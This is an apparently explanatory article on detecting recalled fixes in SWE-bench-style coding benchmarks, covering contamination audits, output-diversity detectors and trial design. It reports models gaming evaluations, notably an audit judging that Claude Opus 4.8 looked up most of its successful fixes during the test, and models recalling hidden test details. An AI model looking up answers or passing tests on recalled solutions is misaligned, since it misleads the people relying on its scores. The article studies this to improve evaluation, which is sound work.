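# Detecting memorised solutions in SWE-bench-style coding tests from how a model generates its answer

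## Repository-repair tests and the problem of recalled fixes

A repository-repair test measures whether an AI model can fix real software bugs. The evaluator gives the model a bug report and the project's code from before the repair, then runs the project's tests on the model's change. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the best-known test of this kind, *SWE-bench*, from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, where developers host code and discuss changes to it.

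The developers of those projects fixed the bugs in public, so the answers were already on the open web when AI companies gathered their training data. A model can therefore pass either by working out a repair or by recalling the one the developers wrote. The score is the same either way, so an evaluator needs other evidence to tell which happened.

### How a task is built and scored

A task begins as a pull request, a code change that someone submits for a project's maintainers to review. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 of them and kept those that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the candidates where at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

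The model receives the bug report, which averages 195 words, and a snapshot of the repository from before the fix, which averages 438,000 lines. It does not see the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Others already pass and should still pass afterwards, which checks that the repair hasn't broken something else. Each task also has a gold patch, the project developers' own fix for the bug, which serves as the reference solution. Gold patches average 32.8 added or removed lines, but a few very large ones raise that average, and the three examples discussed below have between two and seven.

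To score an attempt, the evaluator applies the model's patch to the snapshot and runs the tests. A task counts as solved only if every test passes, and the benchmark score is the percentage of tasks solved. The evaluator never compares the model's patch with the gold patch.

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up subset of SWE-bench, in August 2024. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), three software experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems for vague descriptions and unfair tests, and 500 problems were kept. Models now usually attempt these problems as agents, opening files, running commands and editing code over many steps. The research group Epoch AI gives the agent no network access and deletes all repository history later than the bug report, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*. Both precautions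 block run-time look-up, in which a model finds the published fix during the test, but they don't prevent a model from recalling a fix it learned in training.

### Exposure, recall and the score

Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's problems or solutions in a model's training data. A model trained on them may still be unable to reproduce them. A memorised solution is a patch, or its essential content, that the model recalls from training instead of working it out from the task. Recalling a patch may not change the score if the model would have fixed the bug anyway. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) credits Magar and Schwartz with distinguishing memorisation from exploitation, their term for when the stored item changes the answer. They found that a model can memorise test items without exploiting them.

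Contamination is easy to establish for SWE-bench Verified. In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) searched The Stack v2, a very large public collection of code for training models, and found all 12 source repositories and 78.9% of the gold patches. This happens because people who assemble training data copy recent snapshots of repositories, which normally still contain fixes made years ago.

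The effect of recall on scores is much harder to measure. For a single task, it is the model's probability of passing minus the probability the same model would have had without the solution in its training data. In an invented example, these probabilities might be 0.97 and 0.95 on an easy bug, so recall adds two percentage points. On a task whose tests depend on a detail missing from the bug report, they might be 0.90 and 0.05, so recall accounts for nearly the whole result. An outside evaluator can estimate the first probability but not the second, because that would require retraining the model without the solution.

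Researchers therefore use indirect checks for recalled fixes. Jimenez and colleagues compared tasks from before and after the start of 2023. Claude 2, given the files that needed editing, solved 4.87% of the older tasks and 4.23% of the newer ones. They took the small gap as a promising sign that models were unlikely to "cheat" by generating a newer version of the code, but with scores this low, the comparison could have detected only a very large effect. Wu and colleagues removed the tasks they judged contaminated and rescored the top ten leaderboard submissions. Success rates on medium-difficulty tasks fell by more than 20% in relative terms. The fall shrank from 40% for 2023 to 5% for 2025, which they read as a sign that newer models generalise better.

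That is suggestive, but the tasks left after filtering differ from the rest in more than exposure. Many remain because developers later removed or rewrote the repaired code, and such code may have been harder to fix.

### OpenAI's audit of February 2026

OpenAI published its audit on 23 February 2026. The first half, which covers the tests, shows how recalling a fix can raise a model's score. OpenAI took 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently over 64 runs and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the problems. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, whose name does not appear in the bug report. A sound repair that uses any other name fails, which gives an advantage to a model that remembers the developers' version.

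OpenAI had noticed something like this in its GPT-5.2 model, which solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The model's reasoning for one of them included `edit_only`, an unstated parameter that the tests required.

The second half tests for recall directly. For every problem in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task's identifier, description, gold patch and tests, and had it question three other models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had 15 turns per problem. It could change the system prompt, the question and the opening words of the other model's reply, and adapt its approach to what had worked. After each turn, a judge model labelled how much new task-specific information the response revealed and graded its contamination from "none" to "strong". GPT-5 might have leaked the answer itself, so a second judge checked the strong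 cases for leaks. OpenAI staff then read the strong examples that the company published.

OpenAI concluded that all the models it tested could reproduce the gold patch, or exact details of the problem statement, for some tasks. It did not say how many tasks reached "strong" for each model, so the audit shows that recall occurs but not how common it is. OpenAI ran the same procedure on SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, and found fewer, milder cases and no complete verbatim gold patch. Some of that difference may be due to length, because a long patch is harder to reproduce exactly than a two-line one.

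The strongest of the three published examples comes from Gemini 3 Flash, on a bug in the web framework Django. Django's username check accepted names ending in a newline, because `$` in a Python search pattern also matches just before a final newline. The developers replaced `$` with `\Z` in two places. Gemini produced both changed lines, with the correct line numbers, when given only the identifier django-11099.

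In the bug report, *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, Grosse had also suggested changing the start of the pattern from `^` to `\A`, but the developers and Gemini both kept `^`. Gemini's diff also has the old wording of the neighbouring error message, which Django has since rewritten, so the model was not simply repeating a recent copy of the file.

Claude Opus 4.5's example concerns astropy-13236, from a Python library for astronomy. GPT-5 gave it the topic of the issue and prompted it for the file, the function, a comment and the code beneath it. Opus supplied all of these correctly, with the comment word for word. But the developers' fix deleted those lines, so everything Opus recalled was in the repository before the repair, where any model attempting the task could read it. The bug report, as copied in Lightrun's *Consider removing auto-transform of structured column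 into NdarrayMixin*, also contained the comment and the code. GPT-5 had already disclosed in its prompt that the fix stopped the automatic conversion. The example is therefore good evidence that Opus had seen the project's code or the discussion around it, but weak evidence that it had memorised the fix.

OpenAI describes GPT-5.2's output for django-11451 as the exact gold patch, so this example needs a closer look. The bug was an unnecessary database query when someone tries to log in without a username or password. GPT-5 supplied the identifier and part of the description, and asked for the code change. The two versions of the function are below, with repeated detail shortened.

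| Line | Gold patch | GPT-5.2's diff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `def authenticate(...)` | `def authenticate(...)` |
| 2 | `if username is None:` | **added:** `if username is None or password is None:` |
| 3 | `username = kwargs.get(...)` | **added:** `return` |
| 4 | **added:** `if username is None or password is None:` | `UserModel = get_user_model()` |
| 5 | **added:** `return` | `if username is None:` |
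| 6 | `try:` | `username = kwargs.get(...)` |
| 7 | `user = ...` (database query) | `try:` |

The two added lines are the same as in the gold patch, and GPT-5.2's answer also has the right file and method. But the diff wrongly puts the guard before the lines that look for a username under another label, instead of after them. The diff also has an assignment to `UserModel` that the original function lacks at that point, and its header has the wrong line numbers. GPT-5.2's answer includes a note that the diff is approximate.

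The misplacement matters on a site that identifies people by email address, if the calling code passes the address as `email` rather than `username`. The `username` argument is then empty. The developers' version fills it in from `email` before checking it, but GPT-5.2's version checks it first, so the login fails. Debian's *test_auth_backends.py*, a copy of Django's tests from a later release, includes a login by email that would fail with GPT-5.2's version. If the benchmark task runs the same test, the recalled patch scores zero as written.

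GPT-5.2 therefore recalled the fix's content but did not reproduce it verbatim. It may not have recalled the patch itself, since the two added lines also appear in Augustin's bug report, *ModelBackend.authenticate() shouldn't make a database query when username is None*.

### Where the scores stand in late 2026

At the time of the audit, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The best Verified score had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. On Pro's 731 public tasks, the leading models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI then estimated that about 30% of the Pro tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

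Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed". Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026), which announced a new coding model in November, compares eight models on five benchmarks in its main table, none of them Verified or Pro. Researchers have been slower to stop using Verified. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), from July, reports Verified scores of 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 75.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, two models that appear in OpenAI's published examples of recall. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every leaderboard should have an audit trail that includes checks for leaked solutions. Such checks will still be needed after these two benchmarks fall out of use, since any new benchmark that draws on public repositories runs the same risk.

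### What an outside evaluator can observe

The established checks for contamination work on text, and outsiders often lack the data they need to run them. Overlap search looks for the benchmark's problems in the training corpus, which companies rarely release. Membership inference looks for signs that a passage is unusually predictable to the model. It requires token probabilities, the numbers a model assigns to each possible next piece of text, but many commercial models return only the text.

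Even having the probabilities may not help much. Wu and colleagues tried four methods that use them on open models with known training data. On SWE-bench Verified, the methods scored close to 0.5 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. A different approach is to rewrite the problem and check whether the model still solves it. This needs no inside access to the model, but Song (2026) points out in *Cross-Context Verification* that it depends on the quality of the rewriting. A model may fail on a reworded bug report just because the new wording made it harder.

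*BenchChecker* avoids these obstacles. It tests whether a model can complete rare words from a repository, then checks whether the fix was still in the code at the model's training cutoff. It scores above 0.9 on SWE-bench Verified with the same open models. However, it detects contamination, and a model can still solve a contaminated task without recalling the fix. OpenAI's questioning shows what a determined interrogator can extract from a model, which may not be what the model drew on during a scored attempt.

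Song proposes examining how the model generates its answers over several trials, where each trial is one attempt at a problem in a session with no record of earlier attempts. Diversity, which is one minus the average similarity between the patches from those trials, should be close to zero if the model is reciting. Gold similarity measures, from 0 to 1, how closely a generated patch matches the gold patch. Output length may drop, because a recalled patch needs little text around it, and response time may drop with it. The output may also open with the patch, with no visible reasoning before it. When the model works as an agent, its trajectory, the recorded sequence of its actions and outputs, may show it going to a file or using a name that nothing in the task had pointed to.

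A model also produces short, quick and nearly identical patches when a bug is easy and has one natural repair, so these signs are not specific to recall. Wu and colleagues rejected a plain comparison with the gold patch for this reason, and also because it can miss recall when a model has memorised the logic of a fix but writes it differently.

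## Setting up repeated trials that can be compared

A model that writes the same patch five times may have recalled it each time. It may also have been able to see its earlier attempts, had access to the published fix during the test, or run under settings that allowed little variation. An evaluator has to address these other explanations before attributing the repetition to recall, and most of that work comes before the first trial.

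### The procedure

Song isolates each session by using a new conversation, a clean copy of the repository with no later history, and the same prompt every time. The steps below add some precautions from other work.

1. Choose a dated model version and keep to it. A general name such as `gpt-4o` can point to different versions over time, as *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) warns, and a switch halfway through would look like variation in the answers.
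2. Write one prompt and send it unchanged in every trial. It should contain the bug report but not the discussion that followed, where developers may have described the fix.
3. Open a new session for each trial. Turn off any memory feature, and don't let an agent leave notes or files that a later trial could read.
4. If the model will work in the repository, give it a new copy at the base commit, which is the saved version from just before the fix.
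5. Remove all later history from that copy. Check the rest of the machine too, because it may have a later release of the project installed, with the bug already fixed.
6. Block the web, including any search tool that the model's provider runs on its own servers. Install the software the task needs in advance, so that the agent has no reason to download anything.
7. Fix the sampling settings, the output limit, the tools and the reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before answering.
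8. Mix in trials on control problems, which the model cannot have seen in training and which match the tested problems in difficulty and kind. If the provider's service changes during the experiment, the change then affects both groups.

### What to record

| Item | What to save |
|---|---|
| Patch | The complete patch, and whether it applies to the repository |
| Tokens | Counts for the prompt, the reasoning and the answer, and the reason the output stopped |
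| Time to first token | The delay between sending the prompt and receiving the first piece of output |
| Total time | The time from request to finished answer, with any failed attempts kept separate |
| Reasoning | All visible text before the patch, and any summary of hidden reasoning |
| Actions | Every file opened, command run and edit made, in order |
| Settings | The model version requested, the version served, and the settings actually sent |

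A token is a short piece of text, about 3.5 English characters for Claude models according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. The stop reason matters because hidden reasoning can use up the whole output limit. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* warns that a request with a low limit may end before the model has written any visible text. Without the stop reason, an evaluator could mistake a cut-off answer for a short one.

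Settings are easy to record wrongly. The logs behind *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) listed a sampling setting for Claude that the program had never sent, so the paper had to take its account of the settings from the program's code. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores the temperature setting for Claude Opus 4.7, so a log could show a temperature of 0 that never took effect. A script that leaves out the effort setting compares Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort with Claude Opus 5.5 at medium, because those are their defaults. *Specification Before Generation* (2026) describes the good habit of saving both the version name requested and the one the provider returns with each output.

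### Issue-only mode and repository mode

In issue-only mode, the model is given the bug report but not the repository, and it has no tools to look anything up. Anything it gets right about the code beyond the report must come from training or from a guess. If it names the right file, reproduces the surrounding lines and makes the developers' exact change, a guess is an unlikely explanation. Each trial takes only one request.

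The drawback is that an honest solver has to guess the code it is repairing. A patch normally includes a few unchanged lines around each edit to show where the edit belongs, and if the model guesses those lines wrongly, the patch may not apply. Song tried 45 patches on real copies of the repositories, and only 18 applied, 10 of them from the two Django problems that Song classed as recalled. Some of the variation on the other problems may therefore come from different guesses about the file rather than different ideas for the repair. This makes honest attempts look more varied than they would with the code in view, and exaggerates the contrast with recalled ones.

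A patch that applies doesn't prove recall either. On astropy-13236, all five of Song's patches applied but failed the tests. The bug report quotes the code in question, so the model had little to guess.

In repository mode, the model can read, edit and run the repository. This is the real test, because published scores come from attempts of this kind. (Song's "full mode" seems to be something less. It applies the patches in a container and runs the tests, but Song describes the successful patches as written without sight of the repository.)

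An agent's exploration also adds variation between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models on SWE-bench Verified with two agent programs and two temperature settings, ten times each, and collected 60,000 trajectories. In one pair of runs on django-9296, both at temperature 0, which should make a model repeat itself, the first 93 tokens were identical. Then one run continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file and later put the new method in the wrong place, which broke the code. The second searched a whole directory, read more widely and solved the task. In *WatchPoint* (2026), which tests agents on web development, 11.5% of 980 tasks changed between pass and fail when the same model ran them twice at temperature 0.

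Access to the code also makes patches written without memorisation more similar, because every trial starts from the same lines and naming conventions. A diversity score that would be strikingly low in issue-only mode may therefore be normal in repository mode, so a threshold set in one mode shouldn't be used in the other.

It is best to run trials both with and without the code. Trials that give the model only the issue can show that it knows the fix, but not that it relies on that knowledge when it has the code. If the same distinctive patch appears in both kinds of trial, that is much stronger evidence that recall contributed to the score.

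### Ruling out a looked-up fix

Repository mode also lets a model look up the patch at run time. A looked-up patch, like a recalled one, will be close to the gold patch and much the same in every trial, so neither diversity nor gold similarity can separate the two. Blocking access to the patch can separate them, and so can reading the trajectory, where a look-up normally leaves a trace.

*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain) describes a 2026 audit by Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor. Cursor had an AI auditor read 731 trajectories of Claude Opus 4.8, run at maximum effort on SWE-bench Pro. The auditor saw the problem and the trajectory but not whether the attempt had passed. It judged that Opus 4.8 had looked up 63% of its successful fixes. Cursor then removed the repository history, restricted web access and ran the benchmark again. Opus 4.8's score fell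 from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The score of the older Opus 4.6, which Song tested, fell by less than one point.

Opus 4.8 scored 87.1%, or about 637 solved tasks, and the auditor judged that it had looked up the fixes for 63% of those, or about 400. Without look-up, its score fell to 73.0%, a drop of only about 103 tasks. If the auditor was roughly right, the model could still solve most of the tasks whose fixes it had looked up. It may have worked out those fixes or recalled them, so the 73.0% may still include recall.

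The fall in score is also an imperfect measure of looking up solutions, because the same restrictions block harmless uses of the web, such as reading documentation. Jain adds that the number of attempts rose when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping. SWE-bench has since removed later history from its ready-made test environments, but Cursor's copies dated from before that change, so anyone reusing old copies should check whether they still contain it.

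### Why answers differ at temperature 0

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature, written T, controls how far the highest-scoring token is favoured. If token i has score yᵢ, then

P(i) = e^(yᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(yⱼ/T)

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. Take two candidates with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at T = 1. At T = 0.5 they become 0.69 and 0.31, and as T approaches 0 the first approaches 1. At a setting of 0, the software simply takes the top-scoring token. The same prompt should then always give the same answer.

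A model often gives different outputs to the same prompt, even at temperature 0. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, gave five models the same multiple-choice questions ten times at that temperature. On one set of reasoning questions, GPT-4o chose the same answer in all ten runs for 99.6% of the questions, but its full text was identical for only 46%. On college mathematics, the figures were 50% and zero. Longer outputs were less stable. The text around a patch may vary when the patch does not, so an evaluator should extract the patch from each output and compare only the patches.

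The cause is that computers keep a limited number of digits when they add, so the order of a sum can change its result. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds back to 1000, and adding another 4 again gives 1000. Adding the two 4s first gives 1008, which rounds to 1010. A model's scores come from an enormous number of such sums.

The order changes because a provider's server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the number of requests affects how the chips divide up each sum. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that the calculation is repeatable if the whole batch is the same, but a customer can't control who else is using the server. Different hardware or software can also change the result. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny numerical difference can change which one ranks higher, and everything after that point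 may change. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) still describes this as a problem for evaluations.

Thinking Machines asked one open model for 1,000 answers to the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. When it used calculations that do not depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. Atil and colleagues also got repeatable answers from a small model when they ran it on their own machines without the usual speed optimisations. An evaluator who has the model's weights can therefore remove this variation, but one who relies on a commercial service generally cannot.

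### What temperature 0 and normal sampling reveal

Song's method assumes that recalled answers repeat at temperature 0, while worked-out answers vary because of this noise. The assumption that worked-out answers vary is weak for short patches. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the noise on several kinds of chip and found that it hardly changed token probabilities close to 0 or 1, but had a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. An answer therefore varies at temperature 0 only if the leading tokens are nearly tied at some point, which may never happen in a short answer. All 1,000 of the Feynman texts were the same for their first 102 tokens, and Song's two recalled Django answers were not much longer, averaging 154 and 256 tokens.

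Normal sampling, usually at a temperature of 1, picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so repeated trials show how strongly the model prefers its answer. If the model gives each token in a 60-token patch a probability of 0.999, it writes the whole patch in 94% of trials, compared with only 0.2% if each token has a probability of 0.9. At temperature 0, the two cases look the same because the model always picks the most probable token. A recalled patch may not repeat exactly under normal sampling, since one free choice, such as the wording of a comment, is enough to make the texts differ. The evaluator should therefore look for nearly identical patches.

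Temperature can also change how well a model performs. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0 with the same agent program. For Devstral-2, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

Models also differ in how much they repeat themselves. *Cross-Model Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions* (2026) requested 120 exercise plans from each of three models at temperature 0. GPT-4.1 produced 120 different texts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced 84, and Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 33. The task had no gold patch to recall, so Gemini's repetition has some other cause. An evaluator therefore needs a separate baseline for each model, which is another reason to run control problems.

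Users can no longer choose the temperature for many current models. According to Real Python, Anthropic's service rejects any temperature other than 1 for models released after Claude Opus 4.6, so nobody outside Anthropic can repeat Song's temperature-0 procedure on those models. A threshold from that procedure has no clear meaning at a different temperature. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) had to run GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 at their providers' defaults for similar reasons.

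### How many trials to run

If a model writes its most likely patch with probability p in a single trial, and the trials are independent, it writes that patch in all n trials with probability pⁿ.

| p | 5 trials | 10 trials | 20 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.0008 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

Song used five trials, which are enough to detect a model that is evenly split between two repairs. If it produces a given patch with probability 0.5, it will produce that patch in all five trials only 3% of the time. Five trials are much less informative about an honest solver that strongly favours one patch. If it produces that patch with probability 0.9, all five patches will be identical 59% of the time.

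At the usual 95% confidence level, five identical patches in a row show only that p, the probability that a trial produces that patch, is above about 0.55. It takes 29 in a row to show that p is above 0.9, and even that would not show why the model is so consistent.

A sensible way to save trials is to run five on every problem, then 20 more on those where all five patches were the same. The second round has to be judged on its own, because the evaluator chose those problems for their identical first five patches. Of 100 problems solved without recall at p = 0.9, about 59 would give identical patches in the first round and about seven would do so across both rounds. Of 100 solved from memory at p = 0.99, about 95 would do so in the first round and about 78 across both.

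The formula also requires independent trials. At temperature 0, trials sent within a few seconds of each other may agree because they ran under similar server conditions, so it helps to spread them over several hours or days. Comparing whole benchmark scores is a separate problem. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that detecting a difference of two percentage points typically takes about nine runs per agent, and detecting a difference of one point takes about 36.

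### Checking the files first

A surprising result may come from a mistake in the saved files. In November 2025, the SWE-bench team compared leaderboard submissions with the gold patches to look for copying. Its script ignored comments and extra files, and counted a match only if every edited passage of the gold patch appeared word for word. In an average submission to SWE-bench Verified, 6.7% of the patches matched, or about 34 of 500. One submission, Honeycomb, had a match rate of 78.7%, while the next highest was 13%.

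Honeycomb's match rate was far higher than the share of tasks it had solved, which made little sense because a copy of the gold patch should nearly always pass the tests. The file contained 2,236 patches instead of 500. Of the 500 that belonged there, 16 matched, or 3.2%. The extra patches were probably gold patches included by accident, and the team concluded that it was an upload error. Counting the patches and checking their task identifiers would have caught the error.

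The team now plans to query any submission with a match rate above 20%. That threshold can catch wholesale copying, but a submission could contain 100 recalled patches out of 500 without crossing it. Exact matching also has the weaknesses that led Wu and colleagues to reject a plain comparison with the gold patch.

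## Measuring how much the answers vary

The case for measuring diversity assumes that a model recalling a patch will write much the same patch every time, while a model working one out will vary its answers. Song applied this assumption to repository repair, but it comes from an earlier detector, CDD (Contamination Detection via output Distribution), which Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Generalization or Memorization*. CDD looks for test questions that a model repeatedly answers in nearly the same words.

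Dong and colleagues supported the premise with a calculation. Suppose a model gives each token it writes a probability of 0.95 on average. The chance that a second answer repeats the same 100 tokens is then 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so they concluded that repeated answers most likely come from memorisation. But the result depends heavily on the assumed probability. At 0.99 the chance is 37%, and at 0.999 it is 90%. A model that gives its tokens very high probabilities will therefore usually repeat its answer, whatever the reason for those probabilities.

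They also measured how often a code model's answers matched each other exactly before and after it trained on a set of test problems. Exact matches made up 0.35% of the comparisons between its answers before training, and more than 20 times that share after the model had seen the problems once. This is good evidence that training on a problem makes the answers more repetitive, but it doesn't show what a detector needs, which is that repetitive answers must come from training on the problem.

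A model can also remember too little about a problem to repeat the same answer. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) found that every model it tested showed some recall on more than 65% of SWE-bench Verified problems, but it established only that recall of the patch or tests exceeded 18%. A model that remembers just the name of the file may write a different patch each time.

### How CDD works

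CDD needs only the text of a model's answers:

1. Ask the question once at temperature 0 and keep the answer as a reference.
2. Ask it 50 more times at temperature 0.8.
3. For each of the 50 answers, find the edit distance to the reference, which is the smallest number of tokens to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other.
4. Work out what share of the 50 answers are close to the reference.

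If s₀ is the reference, s₁ to sₙ are the other answers and ED is the edit distance, then

Peak = (number of answers with ED(sᵢ, s₀) ≤ α × l) / n

Here l is the length of the longest answer, capped at 100 tokens, and α is 0.05. An answer of 100 tokens therefore counts as close if it is within five edits of the reference. CDD labels the question as leaked if Peak is above a threshold ξ of 0.01. With 50 answers, one close match gives a Peak of 0.02, which is enough for the question to be labelled as leaked.

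The method measures each answer's distance from the model's temperature-0 answer, which Dong and colleagues assumed would be whatever the model had memorised. They first considered measuring the distance to the published solution, but rejected this because a model may have trained on a different solution to the same problem.

The test of CDD used four open models of about seven billion parameters. Two received extra training on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, and two on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The training repeated the leaked questions up to 20 times. CDD was then used to predict whether the model had seen the question in each of 2,224 model-question pairs. It was right for 71.5% of the programming pairs and 70.6% of the mathematics pairs, compared with 56.3% and 65.6% for the best of the other methods.

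Dong and colleagues then tried CDD on two versions of ChatGPT, with much stricter settings. More than 20% of the answers (ξ = 0.2) had to match the reference exactly (α = 0).

| Problems | Flagged, earlier version | Flagged, later version | Solved, earlier version | Solved, later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 23.8% | 41.5% | 61.3% | 72.5% |
| HumanEval, rewritten | 9.8% | 11.0% | 43.0% | 46.8% |
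| New CodeForces problems | 0% | 0% | 6.2% | 7.9% |

The CodeForces problems, from a programming competition site, appeared after the models' training data ended. Dong and colleagues read the table as evidence that ChatGPT had trained on HumanEval. The difference could also reflect difficulty, because ChatGPT solved ten times as many HumanEval problems as CodeForces ones, and answers may vary more when most of them are wrong. The rewritten problems are a better comparison, but the rewriting included translation into German, French and Chinese, and ChatGPT also solved fewer of these than of the originals. In every row, the version that solved more problems also had at least as many flagged.

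### What later tests of CDD found

Later researchers repeated the exercise with other models and other kinds of training, and CDD mostly did no better than guessing.

Sela (2026), in *No Memorization, No Detection*, tested CDD on three small models of 70 to 410 million parameters. Sela put test problems into their training data once, five times or ten times, and varied the share of each model's parameters that training could change. When the problems appeared once, CDD's accuracy on the largest model was between 0.50 and 0.53, where 0.50 is guessing. A check based on token probabilities reached 1.00 in one of the same conditions. CDD worked only after heavier training. With ten copies of each mathematics problem, its accuracy rose from 0.51 when training could change about 0.2% of the model's parameters to 0.92 when training could change about 6%.

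One of Sela's examples, a question about how many crayons someone has, shows why. The correct answer is 29. The lightly trained model's training data contained the solution ten times, yet the model answered 42 at temperature 0 and 38 in another sample. After full training, it wrote out the stored solution word for word both times.

This result is less of a problem for an evaluator who cares about memorised solutions. The lightly trained model was contaminated but had no solution to recall, so CDD correctly found no repetition. Sela's experiment supports the idea that verbatim recall produces repeated answers. It provides little evidence about whether a capable model also repeats answers it has worked out, because models this small rarely solve such problems.

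Contamination is even harder to detect in models that reason at length before answering. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained four such models on half the questions in six benchmarks, along with worked reasoning. The models' average scores rose by 2.7 to 11.8 percentage points. CDD's AUC, the probability that it ranks a leaked question above a clean one, was between 0.50 and 0.56. Wang and colleagues suggest that these models learn a way of reasoning instead of a fixed text, which also makes them more confident on similar questions they haven't seen.

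Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, tested how well leaks can be detected when they occur during reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts at problems. CDD's average AUC was 0.51 on one model and 0.50 on another. They also observed that a model's outputs can become narrow and predictable on clean problems, so narrowness alone is an unreliable sign of contamination.

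Their alternative is to ask the model for an answer, show it that answer and ask for a different solution. They then compare how uncertain the model was at each token of the two answers. If the model had trained on the problem, the second answer tends to follow the same path as the first. This method raised the average AUC to 0.70 and 0.64 on the same two models, which is still far from reliable, and it requires access to token probabilities.

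None of these studies tested models on repository repair, where the answer is a patch that can be much shorter than a chain of mathematical reasoning. A model may repeat a short memorised patch word for word, although it would not repeat a long answer that way.

### The Cross-Context Verification formulas

CDD compares every answer with one reference, while Song compares every pair of patches from the same problem, so five trials give ten pairs. The similarity of a pair combines three measures, each from 0 to 1.

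| Measure | Weight | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax tree | 0.4 | The structure of the code, as a tree of statements and expressions |
| Line BLEU | 0.3 | Short runs of words and symbols that the patches share |
| Edit distance | 0.3 | The number of single-character changes between the texts |

A syntax tree ignores spacing and comments. The tree distance is the number of nodes to insert, delete or relabel to turn one tree into the other, divided by the size of the tree. It has the largest weight because Song wants two patches with the same structure to count as the same solution, even if they use different variable names. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures how many of one text's short word sequences also occur in the other, and lowers the score of a text that is too short. The edit distance is similar to CDD's but counts characters and is divided by the length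 of the longer text.

For N trials, the formula for diversity is

diversity = 1 − (sum of the similarities of all pairs) / (N(N − 1)/2)

A diversity of 0 means that all the patches are the same by these measures. Gold similarity, written g, is the average BLEU score between each patch and the gold patch. It leaves out the syntax tree and the edit distance. Song also takes the standard deviation of those BLEU scores, σ, which is 0 if every patch is equally close to the gold patch. The three numbers go into a contamination score:

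CS = 0.5g + 0.3(1 − diversity) + 0.2(1 − σ)

A score of 0.8 or more is high, a score from 0.6 up to 0.8 is medium, and anything lower is low. Song gave gold similarity the most weight because a verbatim copy of the gold patch is the most direct sign of memorisation. The score includes the σ term because recall should be equally accurate each time.

Song chose the weights by judgement before the experiment, which avoids fitting them to nine problems but leaves them without independent support. In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) took more care over a similar problem. They studied how often AI agents reproduce developers' fixes for security flaws, and found that ordinary text measures misjudge patches. Such measures can treat adding a line and removing one as alike, although the edits have opposite effects. A reworded comment or error message also lowers the similarity score, even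 when the repair is the same.

Their own measure, DiffBLEU, keeps added and removed lines apart, ignores comments, replaces literal text and numbers with placeholders, and compares the control flow and data flow around the change. They label a patch as memorised if it scores above 0.75. When they checked a sample by hand, they found no false positives, and only 1.1% of the patches below the cut-off should have been above it. A person checking by hand can judge whether two patches match but not where the model got its patch, so "memorised" here means "very similar to the developers' fix". On average, 25% of the agents' patches scored above the cut-off.

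Song's gold similarity is open to the same criticisms because it relies on BLEU alone. An evaluator can reduce the problem by removing comments, file headers and unchanged lines before comparing. Unchanged lines matter most in repository mode, where every trial copies them from the same file.

### A worked example

Suppose that a function fails when its input `x` is missing, and that three trials produce these one-line patches:

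- Patch A: `if x is None: return`
- Patch B: `if x is None: return`
- Patch C: `if not x: return`

Patches A and B are identical, so their similarity is 1. Comparing patch C with each of them gives the same result.

A's syntax tree has six nodes and C's has five. Turning one tree into the other takes four changes, so their similarity is 1 − 4/6 = 0.33. For the edit distance, A has 20 characters and C has 16. Turning one into the other takes eight changes, so their similarity is 1 − 8/20 = 0.60.

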